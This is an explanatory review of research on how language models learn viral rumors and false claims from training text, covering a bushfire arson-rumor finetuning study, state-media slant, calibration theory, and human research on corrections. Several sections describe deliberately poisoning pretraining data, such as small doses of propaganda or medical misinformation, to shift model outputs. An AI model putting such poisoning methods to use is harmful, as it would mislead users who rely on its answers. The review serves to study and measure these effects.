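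Training on corrected posts mostly kept the arrest claim out of the answers, but it did not make them accurate. In response to the news brief prompt, two of the three models in this group said that 14 people had been charged over fires allegedly lit deliberately, when the number was 24. Half of the group's answers contained a wrong number of this kind, but few answers did after neutral training.

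The false-post models were also unreliable with numbers. Only seven of the 15 assertions gave 183, while others said police had arrested 133, 13 or 18 people. When the researchers asked directly how many people faced charges over deliberately lit fires, these models answered 183 in 22 of 48 replies about a quarter of the way through training, but in only 3 of 48 at the end. Most of the early 183 replies later changed to 133, a number that the neutral-text models also often gave. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to human memory, since people tend to remember the gist of a story longer than its exact figures.

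### Which part of the posts teaches the claim?

The Facebook posts got both the number and the legal wording wrong, so the first experiment cannot separate the effects of the two errors. Tian and Rizoiu therefore wrote four new sets of passages that varied the number and the wording independently. Each set said either that 24 or 183 people faced charges over alleged deliberately lit fires, or that police had arrested 24 or 183 people for arson. A fifth set was neutral. They trained on each set with three seeds, which took 15 more runs. They also wrote four new prompts before training, and using these with all three seeds gave 12 answers per set.

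| Number in the passages | Wording in the passages | Answers stating arson arrests | Answers giving the number 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| None | Neutral text | 0% | 0% |

Whether a model made the arrest claim depended almost entirely on the wording of its training passages. On average, the arrest wording raised the share of answers that made the claim by 62.5 percentage points, while the larger number raised it by only 4.2, or half an answer out of 12. The number 183 appeared only in answers from models whose passages contained it. The same pattern held on the 12 prompts from the first experiment, where the two groups trained on arrest wording made the claim in at least 14 and 16 of 36 answers and the other groups never made it. The rates are rough,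 since with the number at 24, between one and three of a seed's four answers made the claim. The two wordings also differed in length, so they displaced slightly different amounts of background text.

Models trained on the arrest wording also never gave the accurate account, that people had been charged, even when their passages gave the correct number. Models trained on the charges wording gave it in at least half of their answers. Given the same prompt, one model answered that 24 people "were charged over alleged deliberately lit bushfires", and another that 24 people had been "arrested for arson".

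A check that looks only at the number would pass both of these answers. In the first experiment, a search for "183" would have missed eight of the 15 false assertions and flagged any answer that correctly said 183 people had faced legal action. A person or program grading the answers has to judge the whole statement, including what the police did, to how many people and on what grounds. Searching for hedging words is no more reliable, as Grok's reply about the Toronto banker showed. Direct questions can also mislead. In a separate experiment with false capital cities, Tian and Rizoiu found that a model's direct answers about a fact poorly predicted the decisions it made using that fact.

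### How far the bushfire result carries

The training data included only 100 short false posts, far fewer than a viral rumor generates, even after a data builder removes the duplicates. One extra run used only 25 false posts, 0.44% of the tokens, and its model still made the arrest claim in 6 of 12 answers, compared with 5 of 12 for the same seed with all 100 posts. A single run can't show how the effect depends on the number of posts, but this one gives no sign that 100 were needed. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes models trained on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false claim, including a claim that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they in fact rejected. At about 500 tokens per document, that is over 4,000 times as much text as the bushfire posts.

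The bushfire posts, however, made up 1.76% of the training text, which is a very high share for a single claim. In a pretraining corpus of ten trillion tokens, that would be 176 billion tokens about the alleged arrests. A government that controls its country's press can reach a similar share, but only across many subjects. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, with more than 700,000 news articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found that 1.64% of the corpus documents overlapped extensively with those articles. One rumor about one fire season would take up a far smaller share. The bushfire posts were also among the last text the model was trained on before the test, whereas most rumors in a pretraining corpus have a great deal of other text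 after them.

The model was weak. For example, one of the neutral-text models answered the news brief prompt by writing the same sentence about fire activity twice. The two annotators agreed on whether an answer addressed the prompt for only 52.5% of answers, so the researchers did not report results for relevant answers alone. Commercial assistants are far larger and also go through instruction tuning, which the bushfire study did not include.

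Many assistants can also search the web before they answer, and accurate text in the prompt seems to override what the model learned. When Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal categories into four more prompts, the models trained on false posts made no arrest claims in 12 answers, though three answers still gave a wrong number of charges. An assistant that finds a good source may therefore never repeat a rumor it learned in training.

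The timing also differs from that of a real rumor. The researchers could write corrected posts only because the police had published the facts years earlier. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so its original training data may already have contained both the arson story and its rebuttals. A model trained during the fires would have had less training data that contradicted the posts.

The state media study shows that a larger model can also take on the slant of real news text, and that the effect can survive later training. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese in its original training, on news articles that the Chinese government had scripted. They trained separate copies on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched for topic and date, and on a random sample of Chinese web text. They then gave each model standard post-training in English.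 All three kinds of text made the answers to Chinese prompts about China's leaders and institutions more favorable, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After 6,400 scripted examples, the model's answer was more favorable than the original model's almost 80% of the time.

The original model and the one trained on web text both answered yes to "Is China an autocracy?" The model trained on unscripted news answered that the system was a hybrid, and the model trained on scripted news answered no, citing the "people's democracy". The comparison with matched news makes it unlikely that the topics alone caused the change. But the researchers measured how favorable the answers were, and a model can describe a government more favorably without accepting any particular false claim about it. The study therefore supports the bushfire result only indirectly.

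### What popular posts do to a model

The misleading bushfire posts all made one claim. *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looks more broadly at how a model changes when it trains on the kind of short, popular post that spreads on X. The study is often relevant to discussions of viral text, but it does not test whether a model treats the posts' claims as true.

The researchers drew on a million public posts from 2021 to 2023. Their "junk" set contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The control set contained posts of more than 100 tokens with no engagement. Each set contained 1.22 million tokens. They continued pretraining four models on one set, the other, or a mixture, then instruction-tuned them on 5,000 examples.

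The most quoted result concerns Llama 3 8B Instruct and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. When prompted to reason step by step, the model scored 72.1% after training on the control posts and 57.2% after training on the junk posts. Mixtures of the two fell in between, and the score dropped steadily as the share of junk rose:

| Share of junk posts | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
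|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.1% | 71.2% | 69.3% | 64.1% | 57.2% |

With the same instruction tuning but none of this training, the model scored 77.2%, so the control posts also did some harm. It scored 66.6% after training on ordinary web text and 66.8% after training on randomly chosen posts from X. The model trained on junk posts scored a little over nine points lower than either of these, compared with fifteen points lower than the control. Llama was also the most sensitive of the four models. On the same test, the gap between junk and control was 6.7 points for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, and about four for Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B.

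The junk posts were both shorter and more popular than the control posts, so the main comparison cannot separate the effects of length and popularity. Xing and colleagues ran the Llama test again, selecting posts by one property at a time. Posts selected only for popularity lowered the reasoning score by 16.6 points relative to unpopular ones, while short posts lowered it by 10.0 points relative to long ones. Length had the larger effect on finding information in long texts. Popularity thus seems to have an effect separate from length, at least on reasoning in this model.

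It's not clear why popular posts have this effect. A post's text doesn't include its number of likes, so the effect presumably comes from what popular posts say or how they say it. In the main comparison, the junk posts were more negative and angrier than the control posts, and used "I" and "my" more often. The junk posts also contained fewer duplicates, so repetition does not explain the result. The researchers consider differences in tone possible explanations but have not tested them.

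The more important limitation for rumors is that the researchers did not ask the models about any claim in the posts. They tested reasoning, the use of long texts, compliance with harmful requests, and answers to a personality questionnaire. They also did not sort posts by whether they were true, and they say that their analysis cannot isolate the effect of misinformation or conspiracy theories. In the Twitter data of Vosoughi and colleagues, claims that fact-checkers judged false drew more retweets than true ones. Popular posts are still not necessarily mostly false, because many are jokes, opinions or announcements.

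Xing and colleagues' second set of junk posts was closer to false content. They had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, pick out posts with conspiracy theories, unsupported claims or obvious misinformation, along with spam, clickbait and boasts about luxurious lifestyles. Training on these posts lowered Llama's reasoning score from 76.6% to 67.7%, a smaller drop than training on posts chosen by popularity and length together. The drop disappeared when high-quality posts made up a fifth of the mixture.

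The kinds of mistakes also suggest that the models had not simply learned false facts. GPT-4o-mini classified the errors in the wrong answers on ARC-Challenge. After training on short, popular posts, 74.8% of the failures involved no reasoning before the answer, and 11.8% involved a factual error. After training on posts selected only for being short, the figures were 29.8% and 33.3%. Part of the difference arises because an answer without reasoning has fewer places for a factual error to appear. Further instruction tuning helped, but even with ten times as many examples, the reasoning score stayed 17.3 points below that of the untreated model. A model that skips its reasoning might also be worse at weighing the sources of a rumor, but the study did not test that.

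### Unsettled claims and stated confidence

None of these experiments trained a model on claims that were still unsettled at the time, and none had a trained model rate its confidence in a false claim. Both gaps matter for calibration. A model that repeats a falsehood as fact in 42% of its answers might give that falsehood a low probability if prompted, or it might give 95%.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, came closest to measuring confidence. They trained Qwen2.5 models on mixtures of true and false statements about settled facts, such as the capital of France, and compared the probabilities that the models gave to the true and false answers. As the share of false statements rose, the models chose the false answer more often and the true answer less often, while the share of answers that matched neither stayed at roughly 25–35%. This suggests that conflicting text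 did not make the models noticeably more hesitant, although the "neither" category is a poor measure of doubt because it also includes garbled and off-topic replies. The researchers also used the probabilities only to determine which answer scored higher, so their results do not show whether the models' confidence was well calibrated.

In *Language models trained on media diets can predict public opinion* (2023), Chu, Andreas and colleagues adapted models to online news, television or radio and asked them questions from national surveys about COVID-19. The models' answers helped predict how people who followed those media would respond, which suggests that a model can pick up attitudes from coverage of an unfolding event. However, the researchers compared the answers with public opinion, so a model could score well by reproducing its audience's mistaken beliefs.

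The bushfire experiment offers a small clue about how a model might treat an unproven claim. One training wording said police had alleged that 24 people lit fires deliberately, without implying a verdict. Some models trained on that wording kept the word "alleged" in their answers, so careful phrasing can carry over from training text, but it did not do so reliably. Tian and Rizoiu also checked whether answers gave a complete account, with the right number, the charges, the correct scope and the fact that nothing had been proven. Models trained on the accurate passages gave a complete account in 1 of 12 answers to the new prompts and 2 of 36 answers to the earlier ones.

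## Why would a model learn a rumor as a fact, and when does the truth win?

A model learns a rumor as a fact because pretraining rewards it for predicting what people wrote, and most of what people write about a rumor supports it. No step in pretraining checks the text against the event. The model can still learn to favor the correct account, mainly when the false accounts contradict each other or when something in the text shows which writers are reliable. Neither condition holds for a single rumor that everybody repeats in the same form.

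### From repeated statements to an answer

Suppose a corpus contains 100 documents about one rumor, of which 95 assert it and 5 deny it. Each document contains the words "the report is", followed by "true" or "false". At that point the model gives some probability p to "true" and 1 − p to "false". The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess costs a lot. Averaged over the 100 documents, the loss is

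Loss = −0.95 log p − 0.05 log(1 − p)

Let p be the probability the model assigns to the rumor, and suppose 95% of the relevant documents assert it and 5% deny it. During training, each document that asserts the rumor pushes p up with a force proportional to 1 − p, and each document that denies it pushes p down with a force proportional to p. These forces balance when 0.95(1 − p) = 0.05p, which gives p = 0.95, the share of documents that assert the rumor.

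Now suppose that 70% of such rumors turn out to be true, and that true and false rumors have the same 95-to-5 split. (All these numbers are invented.) The table compares three probabilities the model could give, using natural logarithms for the loss.

| Probability given to each rumor | Training loss | Brier score once the rumors resolve |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 70% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
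| 50% | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The model that assigns 95% probability is perfectly calibrated to the corpus but overconfident about the events by 25 percentage points. A model that started at 70%, the right figure for the events, would have twice the training loss, and further training would move it toward 95%. More text with the same split wouldn't correct the overconfidence, and a larger model could only match the 95% more exactly.

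The model can learn the 70% only from text that differs between true and false rumors. Later reports on how each story ended would provide such text if there were enough of them, but they are often missing or don't mention the earlier rumor.

The 95% is also an average over contexts. If most of the denials appear on pages that begin with "Fact check", a model can learn to give the denial a high probability after those words and a very low one elsewhere. The way a user phrases a question can therefore change the answer substantially.

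How often an assistant asserts the rumor also depends on how it turns probabilities into text. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, it will assert the rumor in about 95 of 100 answers. If it always picks the most likely word, it will assert the rumor every time, even if the documents had split only 60 to 40. Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025) describe both outcomes in *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*. They argue that pretraining raises the probability of every answer the corpus gives to a question, without selecting among those answers or summarizing them.

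*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) shows a model keeping two answers in this way. The researchers fine-tuned four models, of up to 4 billion parameters, on two conflicting versions of each fact. GPT-2 XL then gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models were just as evenly divided. Models trained on only one version gave it a probability between 0.60 and 0.66. A model that samples from an even split will flatly state one version to some users and the other to the rest. It will hedge, for example by writing "reports conflict", only if it has also learned to write such sentences.

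### Calibrated to the text

The best-known theorem about calibration in language models also defines calibration relative to text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) call a model calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z make up, on average, a share z of naturally occurring text. The model that gives the rumor 95% probability would count as calibrated under this definition.

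Their theorem concerns arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which no rule could predict. It assumes training data with no errors and at most one such fact per document. Some facts appear exactly once, and their number, divided by the number of documents n, estimates how much of any future text would state facts that the model has never seen. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for unseen statements. It can't tell the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so most of what it generates there will be false. In the simplest version, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

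hallucination rate ≥ (facts seen once / n) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

If half of all lunch posts state a fact that appears nowhere else, about half of what a calibrated model writes about lunches will be false.

Kalai and Vempala's result does not explain why a model repeats a viral rumor. A viral rumor appears many times, and they find no statistical reason for pretraining to produce hallucinations about facts that appear more than once. They also assume that the training text contains no falsehoods, but false text is the problem here. Their formula is also uninformative for a yes-or-no question, because with one possible falsehood for every fact, the third term equals 300 and the bound falls far below zero. *Innovation* (2026) states that hallucination is unavoidable only where the share of unseen facts exceeds the error term.

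The theorem better fits a different failure, in which a model has read nothing about a suspect and makes up a name. A follow-up, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), acknowledges that real corpora contain errors and half-truths, but shows that models would make errors even without them. Both causes can operate together.

Other research finds that models are well calibrated in the ordinary sense, at least before they are trained as assistants. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that in nearly all the pretrained models it tested, confidence matched how often answers were right, even at a billion parameters or fewer. Instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning could each break this match. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise says that instruction tuning and training on human feedback hurt calibration even when accuracy improves.

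But these tests used questions with settled answers, such as school mathematics problems. When most of the text on a subject is right, a model that matches the text will also nearly match the facts. This fails when most of the text is wrong or more confident than the evidence allows, as with many rumors in their first hours. Good calibration on settled questions is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on rumors.

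### How repetition builds up

The arithmetic above describes where training ends up if it runs long enough. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) studied how the model gets there in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* They took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with 1 or 7 billion parameters, and resumed pretraining on its original data, adding 120 invented passages, such as an account of political reform under the fortieth government of Mars. Each passage appeared once, ten times in identical form, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between exposures. They then tracked the probability the model assigned to key phrases from each passage.

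The probability jumped right after each exposure, then fell, quickly at first and more slowly later. By the end, the model knew what had built up faster than it faded. Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded ones but were forgotten faster, so the gains were similar after 2,000 steps. With reworded passages, the model did almost as well on paraphrased test sentences as on sentences taken directly from the text. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one, but models later in pretraining did not gain more than those earlier in it.

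A model may almost completely forget a claim if it goes too long without seeing it again during training. Chang and colleagues suggest this explains why models know little about rarely mentioned facts, and it could also affect rumors and corrections. Developers normally shuffle pretraining data, so documents published over a few days are scattered through the whole training run. The model would often see a rumor that a dozen sites had retold in their own words, but it could largely forget a rare correction between appearances. The denials might then have even less influence than the 95-to-5 ratio implies. This is a guess, because Chang and colleagues did not train a model on competing claims.

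What a model learns also depends on how its training text usually phrases a fact. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) counted how often names occur in Dolma, the open corpus behind the OLMo models. OLMo2-13B agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona had a sibling named Raul Maradona, but did not agree that Raul had a sibling named Diego. In general, the models accepted true statements more readily when they went from a frequently mentioned name to a rare one. When both names were common, the direction made no significant difference. An evaluator testing for a rumor about a celebrity and an unknown person should therefore ask about it in both directions, because a model that repeats it in one may reject it in the other.

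### How much text it takes

Churina and colleagues tested the 95-to-5 question most directly by varying the ratio of true to false statements about the same facts. The models had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and the statements covered 52 facts in styles ranging from social media posts to encyclopedia entries.

| False share of the statements | Answers giving the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
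| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

(The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for false shares of 50% and above, but its results section gives the lower figure for 50%.) The raw figures understate how closely the models followed the text, because 25–35% of the answers matched neither version. Among answers that gave either version, the false one made up 7–14% when a tenth of the statements were false, and 36–51% when half were. A model that matched its training text would give the false version in 10% and 50% of these answers.

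The models usually kept giving the true answer for a long stretch of training, then switched abruptly to the false one. Churina and colleagues take this as a sign that the false version stays latent until it reaches a threshold. But a gradual change in probability would look much the same, because the preferred answer changes only when the false one becomes more probable than the true one. The false answers also affected the models' explanations. Asked for a justification early in training, one model supported a false atomic number by writing that helium has four protons (it has two). The models' answers changed more on well-known, concrete facts than on specialized ones, so long familiarity with a fact did not prevent a model from adopting the false version.

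The experiment's weakness here is that its models were trained on no other text. Two other studies used proportions of such text closer to those in an ordinary corpus.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* paper, Alber and colleagues trained a model on data that included 0.001% medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the problem. Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between, for example, drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. A check like this needs a reference that already contains the right answer, and no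 such reference exists in the first hours of a rumor.

A dose of 0.001% is also a lot of text. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, it is 100 million tokens, or about 200,000 articles of 500 tokens each. Few individual rumors would produce that much text.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of five sizes from scratch on web text that included short passages favoring one company over another (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna). For each pair, they wrote 60 passages, trained on 40 and used the other 20 to test whether the model assigned a higher probability to the favored company's name than to its rival's. They then instruction-tuned every model on ordinary chat and safety examples. The table shows how many percentage points higher the preference was than in a clean model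 of the same size.

| Parameters | Dose 0.001%, before tuning | Dose 0.001%, after tuning | Dose 0.1%, before tuning | Dose 0.1%, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +1.8 | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +3.1 | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +1.5 | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +2.3 | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the smallest dose, 0.001% of the training text, had almost four times as much effect on the largest model as on the smallest. Large models aren't necessarily more susceptible to false claims, because the largest model was also trained on the same 40 passages about twenty times as often. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens of training text per parameter, so the dose was roughly 26,000 tokens for the smallest model and 520,000 for the largest. Larger models may also learn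 more from each exposure, as Chang and colleagues found.

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect in the larger models. At the highest dose, about 40% of it remained in the smallest model and under 15% in the two largest. Passages without question-and-answer labels, which look most like ordinary web prose, had no measurable effect on the largest model after tuning. This is the most encouraging result on dose, since commercial assistants are tuned models.

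The finding by Graf and colleagues may not carry over to rumors, because they measured preferences between companies, not beliefs about events. Chat training may teach a model to compare products evenly, which would weaken a preference for Boeing without affecting what the model has learned about who carried out a shooting. With only 20 test passages per company pair, remaining effects of one to three points are also hard to tell from noise. In experiments by Waight and colleagues, the slant that a 13-billion-parameter model had picked up from scripted Chinese news survived post-training.

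These experiments used "dose" to mean two different things. Churina and colleagues varied the share of text about a fact that was false, while the medical and company studies varied the share of the whole corpus that was false. A rumor can make up a tiny share of a corpus and still account for nearly all the text about its subject. None of these studies varied both measures, and neither is enough by itself. The total amount of text about a claim probably determines whether the model learns it at all, and the balance of true and false text determines which version the model gives.

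### When the errors disagree

Web text contradicts itself on many subjects, yet models trained on it usually give the right answer. One possible reason is that training favors correct answers even when wrong ones are just as common. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In some corpora the errors were random, and in others they all followed one false rule.

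Such experiments usually test whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this test makes the model look more accurate than it is when errors take many forms. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the other half divide evenly among N possible errors. A model that matches these frequencies assigns a probability of 0.5 to the correct solution and 0.5/N to each wrong one. With ten possible errors, each wrong solution gets 0.05, so the correct solution wins every comparison even though the model puts half its probability on wrong answers. With only one possible error, both solutions get 0.5 and the comparison is a tie.

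Krestnikov therefore adds up all the errors:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σᵢ P(falseᵢ))

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50% on this measure, however many errors there are.

| Errors in the training text | Share for the correct answer, 86 million parameters | Share for the correct answer, 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 54.5–56.8% |
| One consistent false rule | 48.8% | 49.3–50.7% |

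At 86 million parameters, the pairwise test on random errors gave 87.4%, which made a nine-point advantage look like a 37-point one. Smaller models showed no preference for correct answers when measured by share, but the pairwise test still gave 72–89%. With one exception, the correct answer had no advantage over a consistent false rule at any model size. Its share fell slightly below 50% because the false solutions were shorter. The exception was a rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, where the correct answer's share was 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this result.

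The paper's title refers to the idea that truth wins because a consistent system is easier to compress than a set of unrelated errors. An earlier version relied on an experiment in which pairwise accuracy rose from 47% to 79% when the number of false rules increased from one to two. On the new measure, the share went from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov withdrew the claim and now treats compression only as the motivation for the work.

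When one false rule was more common than the truth, the model usually preferred the false answer. It did so in 72% of pairs when 60% of the text was false, and in 90% when 80% was false. When the errors were random instead, with four for every correct solution, the model still gave the correct answer 36.1% of the probability, compared with the 20% that frequency alone would give it.

A viral rumor tends to be consistent because thousands of people repeat the same claim. This can make it the most common answer even when most documents don't repeat it. For example, 100 documents might answer the question "who did it?" on the first evening. Forty name the same innocent man, and the other 60 are split evenly among six different accounts, such as that police have named nobody, that two people were released, or that witnesses disagree. A model that matches these frequencies and gives its single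 most likely answer will name the man. After an arrest, the true answer can become the most common one if most outlets name the person charged while the false stories name six different people.

Krestnikov's models are far smaller than commercial ones, and most of the evidence comes from mathematics. A test on Wikipedia text gave a similar result for consistent errors. The models trained on an even mix of original paragraphs and paragraphs with names consistently replaced, so that "France" always became "Japan", for example. They then preferred the original in only 46–49% of pairs.

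### Recognizing reliable writers

A model could do better than repeating the most frequent claim if it learned what kind of writer tends to be right. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models learn this. Truthful sources in the training text may share features, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts. A model that recognizes this group, which the researchers call a truthful persona, can continue a text as one of its members would, even on a subject where falsehoods are more common.

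Their first evidence comes from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activations as it processed a question to predict, better than chance, whether the answer would be truthful, before the model had written any of it. The researchers then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to one set of questions and tested it on unrelated ones. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered the figure to 10%. Human graders' ratings followed the same pattern at lower levels, rising from 32% to 58% after truthful training. On a second collection of misconceptions, truthful training made little difference (54% to 59%, within the margin of error), though untruthful training still lowered the score to 31%.

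In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues built the training text themselves. Four artificial "agents" wrote arithmetic equations in which each operator had a true and a false meaning. In the first version, two agents were mostly right about every operator and two were mostly wrong. In the second, each agent was right about a different set of operators, so no group was reliable overall. A small model trained on the first version carried an agent's truthfulness over to operators it had never seen that agent use. Results from training on the second version varied widely.

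The hypothesis therefore depends on reliable writers being recognizable across subjects, and it seems to apply poorly to fresh rumors. In the conversations that Zubiaga and colleagues collected, confident wording, cited evidence and support from news organizations were all poor signs of truth. A model that learned to write like a news organization from the first hours of coverage would have learned to repeat the rumor. The persona could help more once careful outlets have published corrections and only careless ones still carry the claim.

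Alpaca's questions came from TruthfulQA, a 2021 test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, such as the idea that blood type affects personality. Researchers have often cited it as evidence that models imitate human falsehoods, but later work shows that its scores are a poor measure of newly learned ones. Joshi and colleagues point out that many of its questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer and a model can improve its score by learning to contradict the user. Churina and colleagues trained models to give false answers about basic facts, then ran TruthfulQA and another alignment test on them. The scores did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons. A model can do well on old myths, which the web has debunked many times, and still repeat a rumor that hardly anyone has corrected.

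## Does correcting a claim remove its effects?

Correcting a claim usually weakens its effects but often doesn't remove them. People can remember that a report was wrong and still use it to explain what happened. Similarly, a language model trained on the true facts can answer a direct question correctly and still fail at a task that depends on the answer. The evidence on people comes from decades of experiments, while most of the evidence on models in this section comes from one 2026 study.

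### The warehouse fire

In *Memory and Discredited Information* (Johnson and Seifert, 1992), 64 students read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. Two of the three groups read in the fifth message that a storage closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One of these groups read a correction in the sixth message that the closet had been empty, and the other read the correction in the twelfth. The third group, the control, read from the start that the closet was empty. All the students later answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions.

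| Average per student | Immediate correction | Late correction | Never told of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the paint or gas as if they had been there | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Answers that fit careless storage | 4.0 | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| Share who recalled the correction | 91% | 100% | – |

Nearly all the students in the first two groups could recall the correction, yet they mentioned the paint and gas about three times as often as the control group did. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect.

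Correcting the report sooner did not help. Students who read the correction immediately had little chance to draw conclusions from the paint and gas first, so a failure to undo earlier conclusions is an unlikely explanation. More likely, they kept using the report after reading that it was false, because it explained the explosions and toxic fumes in later messages.

Further experiments support this explanation. Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, found that readers kept using discredited information when it supplied a cause, but not when the account mentioned it only in passing. Offering another plausible cause reduced the effect more than simply denying the first one. In the review *Misinformation and Its Correction*, Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues (2012) write that a retraction leaves a gap in the reader's account of the event, which an alternative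 explanation can fill. Early corrections often can't offer one. On the evening after Charlie Kirk's shooting, a news site could report that the banker in Toronto was not the gunman, but the authorities had not yet named anyone else.

Psychologists still disagree about why corrected claims can keep influencing people. According to *You don't have to tell a story!*, readers may fail to incorporate the correction into their understanding of the event, or they may later recall the false version without the correction. Retractions also seem to be harder to process than other information. In belief-updating experiments by Gonçalves and coauthors, people changed their beliefs about a third less after a retraction than after equivalent new information. The journal version, *Retractions*, reports that people also responded more slowly and less accurately to retractions.

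### How much corrections help

An experiment can measure how much a correction helped by comparing people who saw a false claim and its correction with people who saw only the claim. It can also measure how much of the claim's effect remains by comparing the corrected group with people who never saw the claim. A correction may help a lot and still leave much of the effect.

Mixing the two comparisons led to a dispute about correcting false scientific claims, such as those about vaccines. In a widely cited meta-analysis, Chan and Albarracín gave the remaining effect a minus sign and averaged it with the effect of the correction. Suppose a false claim raises belief by ten points and a correction lowers it by five. The correction counts as +5 and the remaining effect as −5, so the average is zero, even though the correction undid half the increase. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) argued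 in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that this pooling explains why the meta-analysis found no significant benefit (d = 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero).

In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended the average as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a false belief. They also reported the effect of corrections alone as d = 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), which means about 65% of people who saw a correction would believe the claim less than the average person who saw only the claim. The two sides therefore agree that corrections help. The true effect may be smaller, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections fail.

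Estimates of how much corrections help vary widely. *Debunking*, a 2017 meta-analysis covering many subjects, found that corrections had a large effect (d between 1.14 and 1.33), but that the false claims still had a large effect after correction (0.75 to 1.06). Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections worked far better on claims invented for experiments (r = 0.48) than on real-world misinformation (0.14). Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, warns against taking such averages at face value because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. The finding that corrections help is therefore more reliable than any estimate of how much they help.

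Viral rumors are probably among the harder claims to correct. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small, barely significant effect after correction. They also found that corrections worked less well when the claim came from a credible source, when people had seen it many times, or when the correction was delayed. Many rumors meet all three conditions, because news sites retell them and corrections often take hours or days to appear.

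### Fading and backfire

The benefit of a correction can fade quickly. In two experiments with a total of 6,983 participants, *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* found that fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect was gone within two weeks. Reminders of the correction made the effect last longer. However, Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) describes 28 experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom in which the benefit lasted more than two weeks. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organization with an interest in the result, but the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* also reports that fact-checks worked in those four countries.

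Studies have rarely found that correcting a false claim strengthens belief in it. Before those studies, researchers worried about such backfire effects. Lewandowsky and colleagues warned that repeating a myth to deny it could make it more familiar and therefore more believable. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* tested corrections that people read without first seeing the false claim. After a week, these corrections no longer reduced people's reliance on the claim, but they didn't increase it either. Skeptical readers showed tentative signs of backfire, but only on some measures.

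### Remembering the gist

Fuzzy-trace theory, a theory from psychology, holds that people store the gist of what they read separately from details such as exact figures, and that the gist lasts longer. Tian and Rizoiu apply this idea to the bushfire models. A reader of the bushfire posts might forget the number 183 but still remember that police had arrested a great many arsonists. Correcting only the number would leave that belief in place.

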